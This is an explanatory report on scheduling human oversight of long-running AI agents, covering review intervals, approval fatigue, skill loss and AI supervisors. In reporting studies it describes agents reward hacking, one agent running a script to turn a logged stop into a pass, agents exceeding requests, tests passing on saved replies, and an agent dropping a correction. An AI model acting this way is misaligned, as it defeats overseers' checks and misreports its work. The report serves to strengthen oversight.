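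An engineer who spent one full day a week reading would get through about 2% of the output. If the engineer read a random 2% of all the work so far at each check and recognised every error in it, the detection probability, p, would be 0.02, and finding any particular error would take 50 checks on average. Real reviewers choose what to read more sensibly than at random, and when they can read so little, choosing the right parts matters far more than reading quickly.

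### Work about the agents

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees spent about 10% of their interactive sessions managing agents instead of doing the task itself, which the study calls "meta-work". By spring 2026, the share had risen to 22%. Among the staff who run the company's computing infrastructure, it was 29%.

Any supervisor would recognize some of this work. Employees write standing instructions, build screens that show what each agent is doing, and have one agent review another's output. Some give their agents performance reviews. One employee built an agent to sort through the other agents' requests.

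Operators have to sort requests because agents are bad at signalling which ones are urgent. An engineer in the study compared them to children who sound as desperate about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. This worsens the queues that limit how many agents one operator can manage, since the operator has to look at a request to find out whether it could have waited.

The 22% is a share of sessions, and a session might last two minutes or all afternoon, so it's hard to turn into hours. It also leaves out the time people spend thinking about an agent's work away from the screen. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, wrongly describes the figure as a share of employees' time.

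Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic sells the agents its staff use, and the newspaper expected it to list on the stock market soon. The reading estimates are somewhat easier to believe than the productivity figures because they make the product look less good. But they come from a company whose staff have unusual access to agents and feel pressure to use them for everything, so an ordinary purchasing department would probably have far less to read.

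### Approving each step or letting the agent run

A coding agent can ask the user's permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a program. The user can approve actions one at a time, or can let the agent act without asking and interrupt it if something looks wrong.

Anthropic looked at how people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code, in a February 2026 study. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for only about ten sessions, according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is one instruction from the user and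 the work that follows it.

Anthropic attributes this to people changing how they supervise. People who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt to correct it.

More interruptions per turn do not necessarily mean closer supervision, because the turns may be longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction from a novice typically set off about 5 actions, while one from an expert set off about 12. The study classified people by their knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code. But if new Claude Code users matched the novices and experienced users matched the experts, new users would interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133.

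The interruptions also don't show how many errors people caught, because a user might stop an agent that has misunderstood the task or might simply have thought of something better. People who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

The newer analysis covers sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led on average to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Sometimes a single instruction led to more than 100 actions. At 250 words a minute, reading the average output would take nearly ten minutes per turn.

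People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. For the catalogue agent, the operator might decide which suppliers to include and leave the agent to work out what "per box" means on each list. An operator who reviews only the decisions about what to do would approve a sensible plan and miss the wrong price for the bolts.

### Four kinds of oversight, and the shortcuts

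Reviewing finished work is only part of the job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits and preferences before giving the agent any instructions
- working out a plan with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result afterwards

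The first two happen before there is any work to check, so a firm that counts only reviewing hours will underestimate how much time supervision takes. They may still be worth doing, since the first error in a failed run tends to come early.

The developers had trouble reviewing code they had not written, and they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test can only find the kinds of fault that someone thought to test for. If the catalogue agent's test confirms that every product has a price, a box of ten bolts entered at the price of one bolt will pass.

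Another shortcut was to read the agent's plan and assume the agent would follow it. This saves a lot of reading, and agents often do follow their plans. But an agent can plan to "convert all prices to single units" and then miss one supplier that sells bolts by the box.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers as choosing efficient oversight over perfect oversight. That is reasonable where errors are easy to fix, but risky if people take the same shortcuts where errors do much more harm.

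Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them used agents regularly. The interviews therefore show what kinds of work and shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many errors get through. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

### Long watches and repeated requests

People's attention declines as they watch for something that rarely happens. The classic evidence is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), prompted by radar operators who missed signals on long watches. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and under 75% after that.

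Developers who watch an agent all afternoon for mistakes have a similar job. Reading an agent's log is more varied than watching a pointer, so their attention may last longer, but a wrong step in a log is harder to recognise than a double jump. Since most of the decline came after the first half-hour, several short checks may catch more mistakes than one long watch of the same total length.

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny after many requests for approval, and it can set in even if no single request takes long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. Nearly every request is harmless, so clicking "yes" without reading almost always turns out fine.

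Suppose an agent asks for approval 120 times a day. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, or an hour a day. Most people would soon start glancing at each one for three seconds, which takes six minutes a day. If only ten of the requests could cause lasting harm, the operator could have the other 110 approved automatically and read the ten properly in five minutes. This would take less time than glancing at all 120, and the operator would be much more likely to notice a bad request.

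This works only if the operator can tell in advance which requests are dangerous. Deleting a database is an obvious example. But saving a new price list looks routine even when the prices are wrong, so he would still need to check the list later.

The rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users might partly reflect this fatigue. Users might also have learned which tasks the agent does well. The approval figures don't show how much each contributes, because users change the same setting whether they are tired of the requests or have good reason to trust the agent.

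Mitchell and colleagues also discuss two biases that affect people even when they aren't tired. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. An operator checking the catalogue could guard against the second bias by reading the supplier's price before looking at what the agent entered.

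### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly that using agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. When an agent takes over a job, the person who used to do it gets less practice, and over time knows less about how the work is done and what usually goes wrong. If the agent rarely needs help, they also get little practice at stepping in, so they are least prepared when it makes a serious mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in earlier kinds of automation in 1983, and called it an irony of automation.

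They add that the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output, so if tired or unskilled reviewers approve bad work, later models could learn to produce more of it.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues review research on people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, and on older automated systems. They do not report an experiment that tracks people supervising agents over months and compares how many errors they catch at the start and at the end. Mitchell and Ghosh work for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the paper openly argues for a position.

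Engineers have reported similar worries. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the deeper skills they needed to judge Claude's code, while others said Claude helped them work in areas they had previously avoided. More than half thought they could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work, so most were still getting regular practice at checking. The models have improved a great deal since then, and people may now get less of that practice.

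One security engineer in the survey recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Seeing the danger took experience, so a reviewer who had never designed such a system, or had not done so for years, might have approved it.

There is better evidence that knowing the work helps people get an agent out of trouble. Anthropic analysed 400,000 sessions, including some that ran into problems such as errors or failed tests. Of these troubled sessions, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passed tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for other users.

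Claude judged people's expertise by reading the sessions, so it may have rated some people as experts because their sessions went well. The comparison shows that knowledge is useful, but not that people lose it by using agents.

A loss of skill would lower p, so reviews would need to be more frequent. Suppose the catalogue operator has entered prices by hand for years and catches 90% of errors at each check. The formula for missed errors gives a best interval of 6.4 hours and a total cost of $15.63 an hour. Two years later, having entered no prices himself, he catches only 60%. The best interval falls to 4.6 hours and the total cost rises to $21.60 an hour.

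He may well do the opposite and check less often, because he sees only that he is finding fewer errors per check, which looks exactly like an improvement in the agent. Any schedule that lengthens the interval after a clean check has the same weakness.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills. The lift-repair firm could have the operator enter one price list in twenty by hand. This would take some time, but he would keep seeing the unusual units and unclear footnotes that cause the agent's mistakes.

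### What reversals can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share later reverted (undone) did not rise. This is the best evidence against the idea that people let more bad work through when they review more work with less attention.

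Wilmers and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic, where engineers were submitting five times as many code changes as six months earlier. They compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the company's software. The share that people deleted or reverted within 90 days did not differ significantly between the two. This comparison is fairer than one between different teams, although employees may have given the agents easier jobs.

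These results make it unlikely that agents caused many more obvious failures. When new code breaks something customers use, developers usually notice quickly, and undoing the change is often the fastest fix. If such failures had become several times more common, the share of reverted changes should have gone up.

Quieter faults are another matter. A change gets reverted only if it is faulty, somebody notices, and that person decides to undo it instead of writing a correction. If faults become more common while people notice fewer of them, the share of reversals can stay the same. In this invented example, output doubles, the share of faulty changes also doubles, and people notice a quarter of the faults instead of half:

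| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 10 | 40 |
| Faults that someone notices and reverts | 5 | 10 |
| Share of changes reverted | 5% | 5% |
| Faults that stay in the software | 5 | 30 |

Nothing suggests that this happened at either company. The example shows only that hidden faults can rise greatly while the rate of reversals stays steady. Even if quality stayed the same, doubling the output would double the number of faults.

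Reversals also depend on the whole process, not just human review. If the agents became more careful, or automatic tests caught most of the faults, the share of work reversed could stay flat even while reviewers approved everything unread. That would be good for the firm, but it wouldn't show that its reviewers can be relied on to catch what the tests miss.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

A firm that wants to know p needs a more direct measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish evidence of how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them, one of three things it lists for the public to be able to track. An operator with one agent can roughly estimate p without waiting for an industry standard.

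One way is to have two people review the same sample of work without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 errors, so the first reviewer's p is about 60%. The second found 6 of the first's 12, so the second reviewer's p is about 50%.

The overlap also gives an estimate of the total. If the first reviewer's 12 errors are 60% of what was there, the sample contained about 20. Together the two reviewers found 16 different errors, so there were probably about 4 that neither found. The estimate is rough because, with numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared error would change it noticeably.

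The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers miss errors independently. Neither assumption is quite true. Both reviewers will find the missing price, but they may both overlook the box of bolts. The real p is then lower than the estimate, and much lower if both reviewers learned the job from the same person.

A firm can avoid some of this problem by planting errors in a copy of the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer finds. It should copy the errors from real mistakes that caused trouble, since invented ones tend to be too obvious. It should also mix them into an ordinary check, because reviewers who know they are being tested will read more carefully than usual.

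## A review schedule for a long-running agent, worked through

An operator can plan all the reviews for a job before it starts, given rough figures for the error rate, the damage rate, the cost of a check and the share of errors a check finds. What to do at each review depends partly on how much an agent resembles an employee.

### What carries over from managing people

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that research on human organisations is a good starting point for managing agents. They used this research to design a system that solves research-level mathematics problems. Agents that collaborate on a proof tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, much as committees do. The system therefore explores several approaches, and a team of agents checks each promising answer. It solved 78% of 23 hard problems. With the same model, a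 team of four agents without this structure solved 57%, and agents working independently solved 35%.

The two kinds of team differed by only five problems, and the experiment tested how to organise work, not how often to check it. The formula for the interval still applies to agents because it uses only rates and costs. The advice not to react to every random change also applies, since a small sample is equally noisy whether a person or an agent produced it. Findings about bonuses, reputation and resentment depend on what people want, and agents do not have the same incentives.

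Lattimer and colleagues list other differences. An operator can return an agent to an earlier state, replay what it did, or copy it and have each copy try something different. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also tend to agree with whatever someone tells them, and often lose the lessons of one task by the time they start another, even with a memory system. These differences affect all four jobs of a check.

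Finding errors is still the main job. Correcting them can take less work than correcting a clerk's, because the operator can go back to the state before the error, as long as the agent has done nothing irreversible since. He can also run two copies of the agent and look closely wherever their work differs, though they may have made the same mistake where they agree.

Correcting the agent still matters, but telling it is not enough. In 2025 Anthropic had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its office. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A clerk who did that would be ignoring her supervisor, but the operator of an agent should assume that a correction will last only if it is written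 into the instructions the agent receives every time, or into software.

Accountability is largely irrelevant here because an agent has no job to lose, so there is little reason to go to the extra trouble of checking at random times. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents are prone to "reward hacking", which means satisfying a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. The operator can therefore check at fixed times but vary what he looks at.

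The last job, judging the worker, means deciding whether to give the agent more time between check-ins or more permissions. This doesn't have to take a year, because the operator can run the agent on a task from last month twenty times from the same starting point and count the failures. The same test would be useless with a clerk who remembers the answers. The result applies only to one model with one set of instructions, so the operator should repeat the test when either changes.

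### A 120-hour migration

Suppose the lift-repair firm wants an agent to move its ordering software to a new programming language, which will take 120 hours of running time. A check takes half an hour of the operator's time, at $100 an hour, so c is $50. The agent makes a consequential error about once in ten hours (λ = 0.1), for instance by rounding prices differently from the old program. Each uncorrected error adds $30 of repairs an hour (d = $30), and each check finds 60% of the errors present (p = 0.6). The formula for missed errors gives:

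T* = √(50 / (0.1 × 30 × (1/0.6 − 1/2))) ≈ 3.8 hours

That means about 32 checks, which take 16 hours and cost about $1,600. The agent will make about 12 errors. Each lasts 4.4 hours on average before the operator finds it, so together they cost about another $1,600. The expected total is close to $3,200.

The table shows what happens if one figure changes and the operator adjusts the interval to match. Detection can't double from 60%, so the last two rows show it at 30% and 100%.

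| Change | Best interval | Checks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 hours | 32 | $3,175 |
| Error rate halves | 5.3 hours | 22 | $2,245 |
| Error rate doubles | 2.7 hours | 45 | $4,490 |
| Damage rate doubles | 2.7 hours | 45 | $4,490 |
| Cost of a check doubles | 5.3 hours | 22 | $4,490 |
| Checks find 30% of errors | 2.4 hours | 49 | $4,950 |
| Checks find every error | 5.8 hours | 21 | $2,080 |

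If errors turned out to be twice as common and the operator kept checking every 3.8 hours, the total would be $4,760, only 6% more than with the best interval for that error rate. He therefore gains more from reducing errors than from estimating their rate precisely.

Automatic tests are one way to do that. If tests catch half the errors as soon as the agent makes them, the error rate that matters to the operator halves, and the total falls by about $930. Writing the tests is worthwhile if it takes him less than about nine hours. A migration is well suited to testing because the old program can supply the right answers. The firm can run both programs on last year's orders and compare the results.

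These totals cover only the migration. Because the operator misses some errors, about 0.25 errors are likely to remain in the code after the last check. One more check at the end, preferably by someone else, would cost $50. If errors did damage at the same rate once the software was in use, this check would pay for itself as long as the remaining errors would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about 11 hours.

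### Leaving the agent alone overnight

The schedule requires somebody to be available every 3.8 hours. If the agent runs day and night, the migration takes five days. An operator who works from 9 to 5 then leaves the agent unattended for 16 hours each night, during which it makes an average of 1.6 errors.

With checks at 9, 1 and 5 o'clock, the expected total rises to about $4,500. Checking every two hours during the day, five times in all, lowers it to about $4,100, because the extra checks catch errors the morning check missed and leave fewer overnight.

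If the operator instead stopped the agent at 5 o'clock, the total would stay near $3,200, but the job would take 15 working days. Running overnight therefore makes sense if finishing ten working days sooner is worth more than about $900 to the firm.

That comparison holds only if damage accumulates at a constant rate. At $30 an hour, an error made at 5 p.m. costs $480 by 9 the next morning. If the hourly damage started at $30 and doubled every 2.3 hours, as in the earlier example of compounding, the same error would cost about $12,000. A sensible compromise is to give the agent self-contained work overnight, such as converting reports that no other part of the program uses, and to leave until daytime anything that later work depends on.

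### Before the agent starts

Park and colleagues divide the supervision of coding agents into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent to correct a fault, fixing it by hand, and updating the written guidance for later jobs. Developers on Reddit described putting extra effort into the plan to save work in the later stages. The plan is usually also the agent's instructions, so the agent will guess at anything the plan leaves out.

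The first step is therefore to review the plan. Some developers had the agent question them until nothing was missing, and others had a second model criticise the plan. For the migration, the plan should list the files the agent may change, those it must leave alone, and the tests that have to pass before the job counts as done.

Stating an agent's limits can help keep it from going beyond the request. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of tasks. A coding agent did things outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but in none when its instructions ended by stating what it was and was not authorised to do.

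Before the agent starts, the operator should also list any irreversible actions, such as deleting the old database or sending orders to suppliers. Software should block each of these until he approves it, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop. In their own projects, Abdo and Brom told Claude Code to stop work whenever it found a changed file that none of its tasks had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks, but work stopped in only four.

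Most of these changes were harmless. A file-syncing program had made several, and Abdo and Brom had asked for others. But once, the agent logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original entry survived. In the same project, the agent took an unclear reply as permission to replace the figures in a chapter, and Abdo and Brom had to order it to restore the originals. An approval should therefore state exactly which action it permits.

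Software that blocks a step can also prevent ordinary carelessness. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), several agents placed a group food order, each for its own simulated user. Blocking the order until the agents had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task.

### The first hours

The operator should check most often at the start, when many faults arise. He could look at the migration after 1, 3 and 6 hours, then every four hours, and once at the end, which still makes 32 checks.

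The better reason to check more often at the start is that later work depends on the first files. If the agent converts dates wrongly in code that the rest of the program uses, it may spend the next hundred hours building on the mistake. Checking early saves little if early errors are only more common. Suppose the agent makes 0.2 errors an hour for the first 20 hours and 0.08 an hour afterwards, which still adds up to 12 errors. The best interval between checks is then 2.7 hours for the first 20 hours and 4.2 hours after that, and the total cost is only about $60 lower than with even spacing.

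### Tests first, then a second model

Software should check the work first, then a second model, then a person. Tests are most useful if they run after every change. One developer in Park and colleagues' study set tests up this way so that the agent would learn of a fault "before it stacks three more edits on a broken base".

People can leave far more work unread when software can check all of it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read it line by line. Tests of ordering software are much less complete, so people need to read more of that work.

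Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measured how well models find changes in a program's behavior that its existing tests miss. They planted five such changes in each of 100 programs. Even with help, the best of eight models scored only about 0.6 out of 1 for identifying the code responsible.

Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw only the log up to that point. Given the original log, they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of sessions, depending on the model. The range rose to 37–61% when software first grouped the log into requests, actions and responses, with links to the source of each. For three of the models, the average with the original log fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. An operator should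 therefore have the second model review small batches rather than a whole day's work at once.

Suppose the migration already has its tests, and a second model finds half the errors that get past them. The error rate falls to 0.025 an hour, the best interval rises to 7.6 hours, and the total drops from $2,245 to about $1,590, plus the cost of running the second model. If the second model tends to miss the same errors as the agent and finds only a tenth of them, the total is about $2,130. This difference is a good reason to use a model from another company, as some of the developers did.

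The errors that get past both may also be harder for the operator to spot. If his detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, the total would be about $2,080 even with the better second model, and most of that model's benefit would be gone.

The second model also needs to judge the work independently. In Abdo and Brom's projects, 39 of 81 recorded requests to the AI reviewer included comments from the main agent, such as claims that it had already fixed the earlier faults. Since models tend to agree with what they read, the operator should have the review process give the second model only the plan and the work. Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a defined input and output.

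### The operator's half hour

At 250 words a minute, the operator can read about 7,500 words in half an hour, which may be a small part of what the agent produced in 3.8 hours. He should start with the agent's questions, the failed tests and the second model's findings, then read a random sample of the rest. The sample is his only chance to find an error that both the tests and the second model missed. If he always reads the same amount, he will read a smaller share of the work as the interval grows, so his detection rate will fall.

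He can use the time better if the agent's report lists the decisions that matter, with the evidence for each. Sun and colleagues added reviews of this kind to OpenAI's Codex agent at three points: when the plan left something important open, when the agent changed its approach, and when it was about to state a result. They tried the reviews on five research tasks. In one, the agent's tests of an online service had passed by reusing saved replies instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. They had adapted the tasks from known problems, so the result doesn't show how often the reviews would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

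When the operator finds an error, he should return the agent to a good state, correct the cause, and add the correction to the agent's standing instructions. Turning the correction into an automatic test is better still, where possible. A developer in Park and colleagues' study complained that an agent can ignore written guidance when it has a lot of other text to process, whereas a program that runs automatically "fires every time".

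Someone should approve each lesson an agent draws from an error before it becomes a permanent rule. Lattimer and colleagues report that agents are prone to "superstitious learning", or drawing false lessons from coincidences. Abdo and Brom accepted only three of the eight lessons their agent proposed at the end of one project.

Somebody also has to act on what the agent reports. While revising a book for Abdo and Brom, an agent noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The main agent copied each of these notes into the log, but nobody acted on them until Abdo and Brom noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

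Park and colleagues describe what developers do but do not establish which practices work best. The order of steps here is based more on cost than on any experiment comparing whole schedules. Tests cost little to repeat, and a second model costs less than a person, so it makes sense for the person to review last.

### Can an AI supervisor replace the person?

Anthropic tried this in the second phase of its shop experiment. In the first phase, Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, had lost money, partly by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company then gave Claudius an AI manager named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

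Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". An operator who slept while the manager was on duty would have left the shop unsupervised.

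Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic noted that they shared many blind spots. When an employee asked to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, both were ready to agree. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The shop started to make money, perhaps in spite of the manager. Anthropic gives more credit to better tools and procedures than to the manager. One such procedure made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius still had to check with a human before paying for anything.

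In a newer trial, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop experiment, had an AI agent called Luna run a store in San Francisco and manage its workers. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, August 2026) reported the first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it did no more than issue warnings and arrange training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

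All these agents ran on models weaker than the best of late 2026, and no trial compared an AI supervisor with a human one on the same job. A newer model might do better, especially if it came from a different company than the agent it supervised. But Seymour Cash failed at refusing unwise requests and Luna failed at remembering the standard, both things a human supervisor needs to do without a reminder.

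Andon Labs uses AI systems in a more limited way to watch its vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people regularly read the agents' messages but could not keep up with everything the agents produced, so other AI agents monitor the work alongside them. An operator could do the same with the migration. The second model can look at everything and call him early, while he still handles the regular checks, irreversible acts and standing instructions himself.

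### Signs that the schedule is too loose or too tight

If the estimates for the migration are right, the operator should find something at about one check in three. After 40 hours he should have found about four errors, though anything from one to eight would be unsurprising. He should shorten the interval if he sees any of these:

- He finds new errors at most checks, which suggests that the error rate is higher than he assumed.
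- Well over 40% of the errors he finds were already there at the previous check, which suggests that he is missing more than he assumed.
- Older errors take far longer to fix than recent ones, because the agent has built on them.
- Late discovery adds more hours of repairs than the checks take.
- The agent has changed something outside its limits or done something irreversible without approval. One case is enough, and he should also fix the control that failed.

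Other signs suggest that the checks are too frequent, or that too many of them reach a person:

- The checks take many more hours than late discovery adds to repairs.
- The agent spends much of the day waiting for answers to routine questions.
- The operator approves requests without opening the work, or tells the agent to stop asking. Abdo and Brom did the latter after a file-syncing program had set off false alarms.
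- Repeated reviews of the same work find little. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, about half of the text the AI reviewer processed went on repeat reviews that followed a report with no "blocking" fault, the most severe of its three grades.

If the estimates were right, ten clean checks in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. Such a run suggests that either the agent makes fewer errors than expected or the operator has stopped noticing them, so he should test himself with planted errors before lengthening the interval.
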